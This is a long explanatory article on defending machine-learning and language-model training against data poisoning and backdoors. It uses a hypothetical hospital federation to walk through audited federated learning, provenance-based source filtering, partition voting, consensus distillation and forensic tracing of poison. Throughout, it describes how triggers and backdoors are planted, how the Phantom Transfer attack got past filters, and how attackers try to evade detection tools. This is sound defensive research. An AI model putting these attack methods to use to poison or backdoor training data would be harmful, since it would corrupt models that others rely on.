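4. For an audited update, a committee repeats the training step using secure multi-party computation. Several computers each hold a meaningless fragment of the data and calculate together, so none of them sees a report.
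5. If the result differs too much from the hospital's update, the system excludes the update and the hospital loses its deposit.

Rounding differs between ordinary chips and the secure computation, so the committee can't expect a perfect match. Su and colleagues measured these differences over 100 honest training steps and found that they stay within a stable range.

The tests of OPFL used the small image model, BERT and a version of Qwen3 with 600 million parameters. The attackers reused old updates, reversed them, scaled them up or changed the labels during training. No attack succeeded, and OPFL didn't reject any honest update. Attacks designed to stay within the tolerated range also failed.

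However, these tests assumed that the committee audited every step under attack. In practice it would audit only a sample, because the secure computation is slow. For five contributors and a tiny model of about 62,000 parameters, the team estimated 1,920 seconds to check all 5,000 updates and 19 seconds to check 1% of them. These estimates leave out communication and set-up time.

If the committee audits a share p of updates and a hospital cheats m times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At a 1% audit rate, a hospital that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of getting caught, while one that cheats once has a 1% chance. OPFL is good at deterring a hospital that habitually skips work, which is the case the team used to calculate the deposit. It is much less effective against a backdoor that needs only one well-timed round. An intruder also has little reason to care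 about losing Hospital 17's deposit. Clipping would help a lot because it forces the attacker to cheat more often.

OPFL's biggest limitation, which Su and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't address a contributor that follows the training procedure correctly on poisoned data. If Hospital 17's data manager adds 250 poisoned reports before the hospital publishes its hash, the hospital will pass every audit. False labels added before then would also go undetected. OPFL caught false labels only because the attacker changed them after committing to the data. Running each hospital's training in trusted hardware would not solve this problem.

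The published hash still has some value after an attack because it commits Hospital 17 to the dataset it trained on. The hospital can't quietly delete the 250 reports and show investigators a clean dataset, which might deter the data manager.

### Proof that the operator filtered fairly

So far we have assumed that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could leave out a hospital's updates, or accept a poisoned update while claiming to have filtered it out. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) combines robust aggregation with proofs that the operator followed the rules.

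Each contributor scales its update to a standard length and sends it to the operator. It also publishes cryptographic commitments to every number in the scaled update and to the original length. The operator checks that each update has the standard length, adds the updates up, and calculates how similar each one is to the total. It discards updates whose similarity is below a set threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the threshold and averaged the right updates. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing any update or learning whose updates the operator discarded.

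In the toy example, when Hospital 17 sends the clipped attack, the similarities to the total are 0.72 for Hospital 3, 0.89 for Hospital 8, 0.99 for Hospital 29 and −0.16 for Hospital 17. A threshold of 0.5 would remove only Hospital 17's update. The filter treats agreement with the others as a sign of honesty, which is the opposite of FoolsGold's assumption, so it would fail if fake hospitals outnumbered real ones. It also compares only the directions of updates, and accepted updates enter the average at their original length, so the operator would be wise to clip them as well.

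Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter against six attacks, with 20 or 30 contributors and up to 40% of them malicious. On handwritten characters, accuracy stayed at about 81–83%, compared with 83.1% without an attack. The filter classified every contributor correctly in five of the six attacks. In the sixth, its classification accuracy fell from about 91% to 81% as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 40%. Across all three datasets, the attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the filter and 2.8 points with the median. The team's earlier filter limited the loss to 1.8 points, but its calculations are much harder to prove.

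None of the six attacks was a backdoor with a trigger, and final accuracy wouldn't reveal one. The results therefore show good resistance to general damage, but resistance to backdoors remains untested.

In these tests, the operator could create and check the proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. The time and storage needed grow with the number of contributors multiplied by the number of parameters. For 40 hospitals and a model with a billion parameters, the 40 billion commitments alone would take up more than a terabyte per round, at about 29 bytes each. For now, the method suits small models, or possibly small adapters for large ones.

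The operator also sees every update, so the system doesn't provide secure aggregation. Lesaignoux and colleagues left that out because combining all three protections was too much for one paper. They suggest that contributors sign their commitments, either in their own names or with group signatures. Group signatures show only that some member of the group signed, so a federation that wants to trace poison should choose ordinary signatures.

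### Tracing a wrong answer to a hospital

If the operator keeps each contributor's updates, it can later look for the source of a bad answer. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) does this by tracking which contributors influenced the neurons behind a particular answer.

TraceFL runs the input through the shared model and measures how strongly each neuron affected the answer. It then divides each neuron's output among the contributors, which is possible because every weight in the shared model is the average of the contributors' weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5, which is the average of 0.9 from Hospital 17 and 0.1 from Hospital 3. Its output is 1.0, of which 0.9 comes from Hospital 17 and 0.1 from Hospital 3. TraceFL multiplies these shares by the neuron's effect on the answer, adds them up over all the neurons, and ranks the hospitals by their totals.

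To test TraceFL on wrong answers, Gill and colleagues gave one of ten contributors false labels for one category, such as a type of tissue in images of the colon. TraceFL identified the right contributor 99.3% of the time on average across six image and text datasets. An earlier method, FedDebug, was right 32% of the time on the image datasets, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. Tracing took 3.7 seconds on average. TraceFL also remained accurate for ordinary predictions with up to 1,000 contributors, and when the team added noise to protect privacy.

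TraceFL's results are impressive, but the conditions were rather favourable. TraceFL works for models that sort inputs into categories, and may not work for models that write text. The faults in the test were false labels, not backdoors with triggers. Somebody also has to notice a wrong answer before TraceFL can trace it, and with a backdoor that usually means seeing the trigger in use.

TraceFL is also limited to ranking the contributors to a single round. If Hospital 17 planted a backdoor in round 50, every hospital would start round 51 from a model that already contained it. Tracing an answer from the round 60 model might then spread the blame across all the hospitals. The operator would probably need to search the saved models for the round in which the backdoor first appeared, then run TraceFL on that round's updates.

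### Marks in the contributors' data

Contributors can also try to make their data traceable by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. The statistical pattern in the 30-contributor language model experiment was a watermark that a contributor could use to show that a model had trained on their text.

When Huang and colleagues had the operator use robust aggregation to filter out unusual updates, the mark became undetectable in every test, including one in which nine of the 30 contributors used it. The model's quality hardly changed. With two marked contributors, only 3.5% of their updates got through the filter. About half of the contributors it removed had no mark, so such a filter can also discard a lot of honest work. An operator that filters updates to stop poisoning could therefore erase the marks by accident, or could do it deliberately to hide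 whose data it used.

Liu and colleagues put marks in images instead, based on the time, the place and a secret key. They acknowledge that a valid mark shows only that someone with the key vouched for the time and place, not that the image is genuine.

### Choosing between privacy and traceability

For phones, secure aggregation with proofs of update length seems the better choice. No single phone matters much, the owners have no contract with each other, and tracing a backdoor to one phone in a billion would achieve little.

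The case for letting the operator see individual updates is stronger in a federation of 40 hospitals. Each hospital has a large influence on the model and is under contract, and somebody can telephone the one that sent a strange update. The operator could clip every update, check its signature and keep a copy. For a model with one billion parameters at two bytes each, the copies from 100 rounds would take up 8 terabytes, which is affordable. Because updates can reveal information about patients, the operator would have to protect this archive as carefully as medical records. Hospitals that don't trust the operator with it could appoint an independent organisation to receive the updates and pass on only the average.

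## Use source labels to find and contain poison

In a pool, every signed report carries its hospital's label, including the 250 poisoned ones from Hospital 17. The operator can therefore judge, limit or outvote Hospital 17's data as a group, without recognising any of the poisoned reports. This works even if the intruder stole the signing key, because the forged reports still carry Hospital 17's label.

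### Retrain without each source

Security teams had mostly used provenance to investigate attacks after the damage was done. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed using it to filter data before anyone relies on the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the training data by source, such as the device or account it came from.
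2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on a small set of examples that the operator trusts.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, drop that group for good. Then repeat the test for the next one.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, runs a similar test on one example at a time. A single poisoned example hardly changes a model, so the combined effect of a whole group is easier to detect. Testing by group also takes far fewer training runs. The 40-hospital pool would need about 41, compared with at least 1,000,000 if the operator tested every report separately.

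In the main experiment, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones supplied 1,000 training points, of which 200 were poisoned. The dishonest devices sent only poisoned points, which were meant to reduce the accuracy of a simple two-way classifier. With no defence, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. The method began to help once the operator had 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect detection.

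Baracaldo and colleagues also varied the number of points per device and the share of devices under attack. This table shows some of the resulting accuracies:

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Testing one example at a time | Testing whole sources | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
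| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The first row is a big success, since a coin toss would achieve 50%. In the second row, the defence left the model less accurate than if the operator had done nothing, probably because it dropped honest devices. Removing an honest group sometimes raises accuracy slightly by chance, and the method treats any rise as proof that the group's data is poisoned. With 50 points per device, each such mistake throws away a lot of good data.

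Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues addressed this in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by adding a threshold. The operator first measures how much accuracy changes when groups known to be clean are removed. The operator then drops a source only if removing it raises accuracy by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation.

That threshold is still rather low for a pool of hospitals. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources will exceed it by chance. The operator would lose about six honest hospitals, and their 150,000 good reports, while looking for one bad hospital. A threshold of two standard deviations would cut the loss to about one honest hospital, but would also let more poison through.

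### When no data can be trusted

If the operator has no trusted test set, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest splitting each source's data into a training half and a testing half. When the operator judges Hospital 17, it leaves that hospital's reports out of the test as well, so the hospital can't influence its own assessment.

In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source's training data appeared to lower the model's accuracy from 82% to 78% when the source's data stayed in the test set, so the source looked honest. When its data was removed from the test set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. The operator can remove a source's test data only if it knows which test examples came from that source.

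Two dishonest sources can still protect each other. In another simulation in the follow-up, a second bad device made the first look useful. Removing the first device lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, although all its data were poisoned. The proposed remedy is to recheck every source that passed whenever another one fails. For 40 hospitals, this could take up to 1,600 checks instead of 40.

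The method stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned if it had no trusted data, but with trusted data it still improved the model when seven of ten devices were compromised. It would therefore be well worth it for the operator to carefully check a few hundred reports to use as trusted data.

### Why the accuracy test misses a backdoor

All these experiments assume an attacker who wants to make the model less accurate, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact.

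Suppose the operator removes Hospital 17's 250 poisoned reports and 24,750 genuine ones, then retrains the model. The backdoor didn't affect performance on clean test reports, so removing it doesn't improve that performance, and losing the genuine reports probably makes it slightly worse. The operator would conclude that Hospital 17 is a valuable contributor.

A larger test set doesn't solve this, because the test would still measure only accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that their method could use a different measure. An operator who already knew the trigger could measure how often it works on each model and trace the poison to the hospital whose removal made the behaviour disappear, but somebody would have to discover the backdoor first.

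The method is therefore a reasonable way to detect general damage and seriously faulty data. However, the experiments used very small models, and a developer who spends months training one large model can't train it 41 times. The follow-up suggests a version that needs less computation. The operator trains models on 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources, with and without the suspect source, and averages the difference over several trials.

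### Why grouping helps in theory

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) explain mathematically why it helps to know which data arrived together, using the simple task of estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each send 2,500 chest X-ray reports, and 10% of patients have a fracture. Because of chance variation, most honest clinics will report between about 9% and 11%. If a dishonest clinic reports 100%, the operator can notice and exclude it. If it reports 11%, it will probably escape notice, but it will raise the overall average by only 0.001 percentage points.

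Now suppose somebody mixes all the reports and removes the labels. The dishonest clinic can mark every report it submits as a fracture, which raises the average by 0.09 points, and the operator can't tell which reports caused the increase. Keeping the labels reduces the possible damage by a factor of 90.

In the general result, a share α of the sources is bad, and each source supplies at least m samples. There are n possible outcomes, and the honest sources may differ from the true distribution by up to η. The error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true frequencies.

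- **Upper bound (Theorem 1.1).** If α is below 1/900 and the number of sources is at least proportional to (n + m)/α², an algorithm can with high probability reduce the error to a constant times η + α/√m.
- **Lower bound (Theorem 1.2).** For any α below one half and η below one quarter, no algorithm can get the error below 2η + α/√(2m) more than half the time, even with an unlimited number of sources.

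Larger batches help because an honest source's results vary less when it supplies more data, which makes a dishonest source easier to spot. The η terms show that differences between honest sources make this harder. If hospitals treat very different patients, an attacker can pass off a larger distortion as normal variation.

The upper bound doesn't cover the 40-hospital pool, because one bad hospital in 40 is 2.5%, over 20 times the permitted share, although Qiao and Valiant say the limit could be relaxed slightly. Their algorithm also takes exponentially longer as the number of outcomes grows, and even the 1,000-clinic example would formally need billions of sources. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) cites a later estimator that needs roughly n/α² sources, or still about two million here.

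Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied a setting closer to the pool, in which the operator trains a model to make predictions. The attacker can see all the data, knows the learning method, and can change anything in the sources it controls. The paper proves three theorems about this setting:

- **Learning is possible (Theorem 1).** Assume that fewer than half the sources are corrupt, that all honest data come independently from the same distribution, and that the type of model is one whose measured error reliably approaches its true error as data accumulate. Then a method exists whose error approaches the best possible as each source supplies more data.
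- **Merging the sources loses this protection (Theorem 2).** If the operator pools everything and ignores the labels, there are cases in which the error stays above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data each source has.
- **More sources are not enough (Theorem 3).** Whatever the method, there are cases in which the error exceeds α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If the share of corrupt sources stays the same, adding sources doesn't remove this error, but getting more data from each one does.

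The method in Theorem 1 compares every pair of sources by finding the model whose error differs most between their two datasets. That difference is the distance between the sources. The method then keeps every source that is close to at least half of the others and trains on their combined data.

For common types of model, the extra error shrinks roughly in line with this formula:

1/√(hm) + α/√m

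Here h is the number of honest sources. With 39 honest hospitals, one corrupt one and 25,000 reports from each, the formula gives about 0.0012. For a hospital training alone, the figure is 1/√25,000, or about 0.0063. The formula leaves out constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful, but they suggest that an honest hospital gains a lot from joining the pool even if one member is malicious. With nine corrupt hospitals the figure is 0.0026, still less than half the figure for training alone.

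The assumption that honest hospitals share one distribution is the weakest part of this argument. An honest children's hospital would have data that looks distant from the rest. Konstantinov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when honest sources differ like this, it may be possible to learn a good model for each source but not one model for all of them.

The theorems also don't rule out backdoors, because they limit the average error on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. The filter could easily miss the poison too. The 250 reports are 1% of Hospital 17's data, so they can change any model's measured error on that data by at most one percentage point, which may well be within the tolerance for honest variation.

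### One hospital, one vote

An operator can also accept that some hospitals may be corrupt and limit their influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and classifies a new input by taking the models' most common answer. A poisoned document can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

If an attacker takes over a model that voted for the winner and makes it vote for the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The number of models that an attacker could control without changing the result is therefore at least:

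(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2, rounded down

Subtracting 1 allows for a tie that is resolved in the attacker's favour. If 40 models vote 30 to 10 that a report isn't urgent, the result is (30 − 10 − 1) / 2 = 9.5, which rounds down to 9. Switching nine models' votes still leaves a majority of 21 to 19, but switching ten produces a 20 to 20 tie.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how the operator divides the data. Levine and Feizi assign each document to a part using its hash, which is effectively a random split. Each poisoned document could then land in a different part, so a vote of 30 to 10 guarantees safety against only nine added or removed documents. Changing an existing document counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers only four changed documents.

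Provenance lets the operator divide the data by hospital and train one model on each hospital's data, so everything Hospital 17 sends affects only one vote. The same 30 to 10 result is then safe against nine wholly corrupt hospitals, which together supply 225,000 documents. This adapts the original method, but the same reasoning applies.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, which the accuracy test doesn't. An intruder at Hospital 17 can plant any trigger, but when it appears, the other 39 models vote as they would have without the poison. For this to protect against a backdoor, the trigger mustn't be able to fool clean models on its own, as Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

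The models must also be independent. If the operator fine-tunes all 40 from the same downloaded model and that model has a backdoor, all 40 votes may be corrupt. Even small shared calculations can break the guarantee. For example, Levine and Feizi had to correct existing code that adjusted every model's inputs using averages from the whole training set. An attacker who registered ten fictitious hospitals would also control ten votes.

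Federated learning can use a similar vote. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) proposes training many shared models, each on a random subset of contributors, and guarantees a prediction against up to a certain number of malicious contributors. If each model used five of the 40 hospitals, Hospital 17 would influence about one model in eight. Using more hospitals per model would give each model more data, but each corrupt hospital would affect more of the votes.

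### The cost in accuracy

Each voting model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is usually less accurate than one trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. With 50 models, the vote was right 70.16% of the time, and half of the test images had a guarantee against at least nine changes to the training data. Using 250 models lowered accuracy to 55.65% and the typical guarantee to five changes, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

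The loss was larger on a harder task. Wang and Feizi used about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories:

| Number of models | First guess correct | Correct answer among the top 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% |

Their rule of thumb is that the number of models an operator can train equals the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples each model needs to reach the desired accuracy. Sorting reports into urgent and not urgent is fairly easy. If 20,000 reports are enough to learn it, the pool can support 50 models, which is enough for one per hospital. If it takes 100,000, the operator can train only ten models, each on reports from a group of four hospitals. A vote of eight to two would then be safe against two corrupt groups.

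Voting can also lower the success rate of attacks that exceed the guarantee. In Wang and Feizi's tests, which split the images at random, an easily learned backdoor planted with 32 poisoned images succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single model and 22.5% against a vote of 16 models. With 128 poisoned images, the rates were 95.0% and 83.5%. The success rate of a subtler backdoor that used 1,281 images fell from 67.4% to 0.4%, so the benefit depends heavily on the attack.

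Voting has another drawback for a medical pool. If only three hospitals have seen a rare disease, the other 37 can outvote them, because the method can't distinguish a dishonest minority from a well-informed one.

### Why voting does not suit large language models

A language model needs a huge amount of text to write well. If 40 models each trained on a fortieth of the text, they would all be much worse than one model trained on all of it, and voting wouldn't restore the lost ability. The operator would also have to run all 40 models for every answer.

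Generated text is also hard to vote on. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so their votes don't add up. If the models vote on one token at a time, an early change alters everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates the guarantee that the answer won't change at all from the guarantee that it won't turn into a particular harmful answer.

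They tested the latter on a model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the typical case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the vote choose a different valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require far more hardware.

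Guarantees for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also used 20 models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, trained on human preferences between answers. With ordinary voting, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid running many models for every answer. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each source's data, then have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the training questions. In one version, the chance of each next token depends on the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. If Hospital 17's teacher gives a strange word a probability of 60% and another teacher gives it 0.1%, the word is very unlikely to appear. They then train a fresh model on the new answers, and only this model is needed to answer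 users.

In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also added its own unwanted opening word. The final model ended 94.1% of its answers with a joke and never used either opening word. In a harder test, three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice along with a useful language skill. The final model learned the skill and gave bad advice in no more than 5% of its medical answers.

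Requiring every source to agree can remove useful knowledge. A joke taught by only three of four sources disappeared completely. The operator can instead accept agreement among three of the four, but then three bad sources are enough to let something harmful through. Under this rule, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad source to 36 in 80 with three.

These results are promising for fine-tuning on data from a few suppliers. But Narang and colleagues built the sources themselves and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. They warn that one actor posing as several sources could create false agreement, so this method also depends on reliable provenance.

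### Limit what each contributor can add

The operator could limit each contributor to fewer documents than an attack needs. Against the 250-document backdoor, the limit would have to be 249, so filling a pool of 1,000,000 documents would take at least 4,017 contributors.

With only 40 hospitals, a limit of 249 documents per hospital would shrink the pool to 9,960 documents, a loss of 99% of the data. It also wouldn't be very safe, because an attacker who controlled two hospitals could supply 498 documents. Fine-tuning attacks need even fewer. A limit of 49 documents wouldn't stop all of them, and it would take more than 20,000 contributors to fill the original pool.

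Such limits make more sense for a public platform with millions of users, most of whom contribute very little anyway, provided each account belongs to a different person.

### How many reports to check by hand

Someone who reads reports at random may come across a poisoned one. If a share p of the reports is poisoned, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

number of checks = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

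Across the whole pool, p is 250 in 1,000,000, or 0.025%, so the required sample is about 12,000 reports. Within Hospital 17, p is 1%, and the required sample falls to about 300. At two minutes per report, checking the sample would take 400 hours for the whole pool and 10 hours for Hospital 17.

The operator saves this time only if it already has a reason to suspect Hospital 17, such as a stolen key, a sudden change in the type of reports, or reports that don't match the scanner's own records. Otherwise, checking 300 reports from every hospital would again take 12,000 checks.

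More detailed provenance can narrow the search further. Suppose the hospital knows that an intruder had access for 19 nights, during which the hospital sent 1,900 reports. If all 250 poisoned reports are among them, the operator needs only about 22 checks. An attacker can make the search harder by spreading the poison over ten hospitals. With only 25 poisoned reports in each, the operator would need about 3,000 checks at any one of them.

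These calculations assume the reader always recognises poison. If the reader notices only half of it, twice as many checks are needed. Random checks may still deter a dishonest employee, because recognising a single poisoned report is enough to identify the employee's hospital.

### Poison that looks harmless

Sometimes a person reading the training data cannot spot the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which every poisoned example looks like an ordinary short answer to an ordinary question. Models trained on these examples still come to favour a chosen person, country or religion that the examples never openly praise.

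The team tested four such targets on four models, using a public set of 52,000 questions. The attack worked in nearly all combinations, and it still worked after each of 11 defences was applied to the data. One defence was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random, but others were unrealistically strong. The team told an AI filter exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and the filter still caught no more than 5.8% of the poison.

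Having another model reword every answer weakened the attack but didn't reliably stop it. With rewording, GPT-4.1 named one target as its favourite on 44% of relevant questions, down from 64%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison did best, stopping one attack out of four, but a real defender wouldn't have such examples.

A version with a trigger also worked and was harder to find afterwards. When the team asked the models direct questions, a judging model flagged something odd in every test of the ordinary poisoned models and in 30% of tests of a clean model, but this method was much less effective on models with the trigger.

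The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. The attack is therefore a more obvious danger to someone who buys a whole dataset from one supplier than to a pool in which one hospital provides 2.5% of the data.

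Source labels also let the operator fine-tune a small model on one supplier's data alone. Any poison in that data would make up a much larger share than it does in the pool, so its effect should be stronger. The operator can then question the model instead of reading the data. Nobody appears to have tested this against Phantom Transfer, but Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of whole datasets and of trained models.

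### Does it help to know which model wrote the data?

Phantom Transfer grew out of research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. As Draganov and colleagues describe the original work, a model that prefers owls can pass that preference to another model through strings of numbers alone. Reading the numbers doesn't reveal the preference, because they contain nothing about owls.

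Knowing which model wrote a document helps an operator decide whether to train on it. In experiments that trained one model on another's output, a trait passed between models that shared the same starting point, but the transfer almost disappeared when the two came from different families. An operator whose provenance records name the generating model could therefore refuse data from an untrusted model that shares a starting point with the one being trained. The operator would need these records because a document's text rarely reveals which model wrote it.

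This rule doesn't stop Phantom Transfer, which worked across model families. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The name of the generating model wouldn't have distinguished poisoned data from clean data either, because the same models wrote both under different instructions.

A dishonest supplier can leave the harmful instructions out of the lineage record and still sign it. To make the record convincing, the supplier would have to generate the data in a trusted execution environment that attests to the exact instructions, or let the operator generate the answers.

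Source labels can help even when the operator doesn't know how a model generated the data. Narang and colleagues tested their consensus method on subliminal learning, using one source with a hidden preference for pandas and another with a hidden preference for eagles. Both sources also taught a joke, which appeared in 86% of the final model's answers, while the model's preference for the two animals rose by only about half a percentage point in total. The method required only a record of which source each example came from, so nobody had to find the hidden signal.

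## Trace poison, remove it and hold its source to account

Source labels limit the harm one hospital can do, but some poison will still get through, and the operator may learn about it only when a finished model makes errors. Suppose a radiologist notices that the model has marked a report of a collapsed lung as not urgent. The report contains an unusual phrase, and when the radiologist deletes that phrase, the model marks the report as urgent.

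The operator should switch to an older model while it investigates, then work through these steps:

1. Confirm that poison caused the error.
2. Find the training data responsible.
3. Follow the lineage back to the contributor.
4. Follow it forwards to every model that used the data.
5. Repair or replace those models.
6. Exclude the source, or warn it if it was a victim too.

### Rule out an ordinary mistake

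One wrong answer doesn't prove poisoning, because all models make mistakes and somebody can fool a clean model by carefully altering its input. To test a suspect phrase, the operator can add it to 100 other urgent reports and count how many the model now marks as not urgent. If it marks 95 that way, the phrase works like a trigger.

Even then, the cause may be innocent. If one hospital happens to use the phrase only in reports of routine check-ups, the model may have learned from clean data that it signals a routine case. To tell whether the data was poisoned, the operator has to find the reports responsible and read them.

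If the trigger is a known phrase, the operator can simply search the pool for it. But a trigger can also be a style of writing, and targeted poison has no trigger. In these cases, the operator needs a method that can trace the poison using only the model's wrong answer.

### Poison Forensics: remove a group and test again

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed such a method. It needs one wrong answer, the finished model and all the training data. The idea is that the attack should still work after the model forgets innocent data, but should fail after it forgets the poison. It works as follows:

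1. For each training example, the tool calculates how the model's last layer would have to change to forget that example. To "forget" here means to give every possible answer the same probability.
2. It splits the examples into two groups, putting together those that would require similar changes.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group while keeping its answers on everything else.
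4. It gives this copy the input that caused the error. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the group is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
5. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't set any more aside.

The tool measures the model's confidence in the wrong answer by its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. In one backdoor experiment, the average loss was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Forgetting an innocent group lowered it to 0.02 (98%), while forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%), so the tool could easily tell the two groups apart.

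The team tested the tool on several attacks, running each 1,000 times. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the tool flagged.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a yellow square as the trigger | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| The same kind of backdoor | 1.28 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 minutes |
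| Backdoor with real glasses as the trigger | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Targeted attack with correctly labelled poison | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

The poisoned examples the tool missed were mostly ineffective. In the glasses experiment, leaving them out reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

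The first round can also help show whether poison caused the wrong answer. If forgetting either group disturbs that answer, the tool classifies the cause as something other than poison. It classified every ordinary mistake and every altered input correctly in the team's tests.

At the lowest precision and recall in the table, the tool would flag about 246 reports in the 40-hospital pool, 242 of them poisoned and four clean. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the standard backdoor tests used data that was 10% poison, 400 times the share in the pool. The tests also used only models that sort inputs into categories, so the results may not apply to a model that writes text.

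### Attackers who try to hide from the tool

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tool worked. In the face-recognition experiment, making the poison resemble clean data lowered precision from 99.5% to 95.9%, but also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%. Adding 10,000 harmless images to confuse the grouping lowered precision to 94.1% and the attack's success rate to 21.0%. (The paper's summary puts the largest drop in precision or recall below 4%, which doesn't match this result.)

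Splitting the poison into two different-looking groups worked better for the attacker, whose success rate stayed above 97%. But it barely affected the tool, because both groups trained the model to behave the same way. These results are encouraging, although they come from the team that built the tool, and other researchers may find better ways to evade it.

### Influence estimates

An influence estimate scores how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The classic method, the influence function, approximates the effect of leaving one example out of training, without retraining the model. Shan and colleagues tried it on the yellow-square backdoor and got precision and recall below 69%. On the 1.28 million photographs, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Part of the problem is that each poisoned example has only a small effect by itself.

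Newer methods compare gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the model's loss on that example responds to a small change in each parameter. If a training example and the wrong answer have similar gradients, training on the example pushed the model towards that answer. One method, TracInCP, adds up this similarity over checkpoints saved during training:

influence = Σ w_t × (g_t · h_t)

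Here g_t is the training example's gradient at checkpoint t, h_t is the wrong answer's gradient, and w_t is a weight for that checkpoint. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters and one checkpoint, and the wrong answer's gradient is (1, 2). A poisoned report with gradient (2, 3) scores 2 + 6 = 8. A clean report with gradient (10, 0) scores 10, so it appears more responsible for the wrong answer, but only because its gradient is longer. A later method therefore uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. The poisoned report then scores 0.99 and the clean one 0.45.

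*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) uses such scores to rank whole contributors. It adds up only the scores of each contributor's most relevant examples, because averaging over all of Hospital 17's data wouldn't work well when 99% of its reports are clean. In tests with ten attacks on image, text and malware data, the method worked even when poison was a small share of the data or came from several contributors at once.

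An earlier system, Camel, can miss poison that comes from several contributors. Camel makes the model forget each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the wrong answer goes away. If Hospitals 17 and 23 each supplied enough poison to cause the wrong answer, it persists when the model forgets either hospital's data, so Camel identifies neither as a source.

Storage is a practical obstacle. Full gradients for 1,000,000 reports and a model with a billion parameters would take about 2,000 terabytes per checkpoint, at two bytes per number. Rose and colleagues keep only the last layer's gradients or a compressed version. If the operator compressed each gradient to 10,000 numbers, it would need 20 gigabytes per checkpoint. The operator could then use the stored gradients to trace poison even after a hospital had deleted its data.

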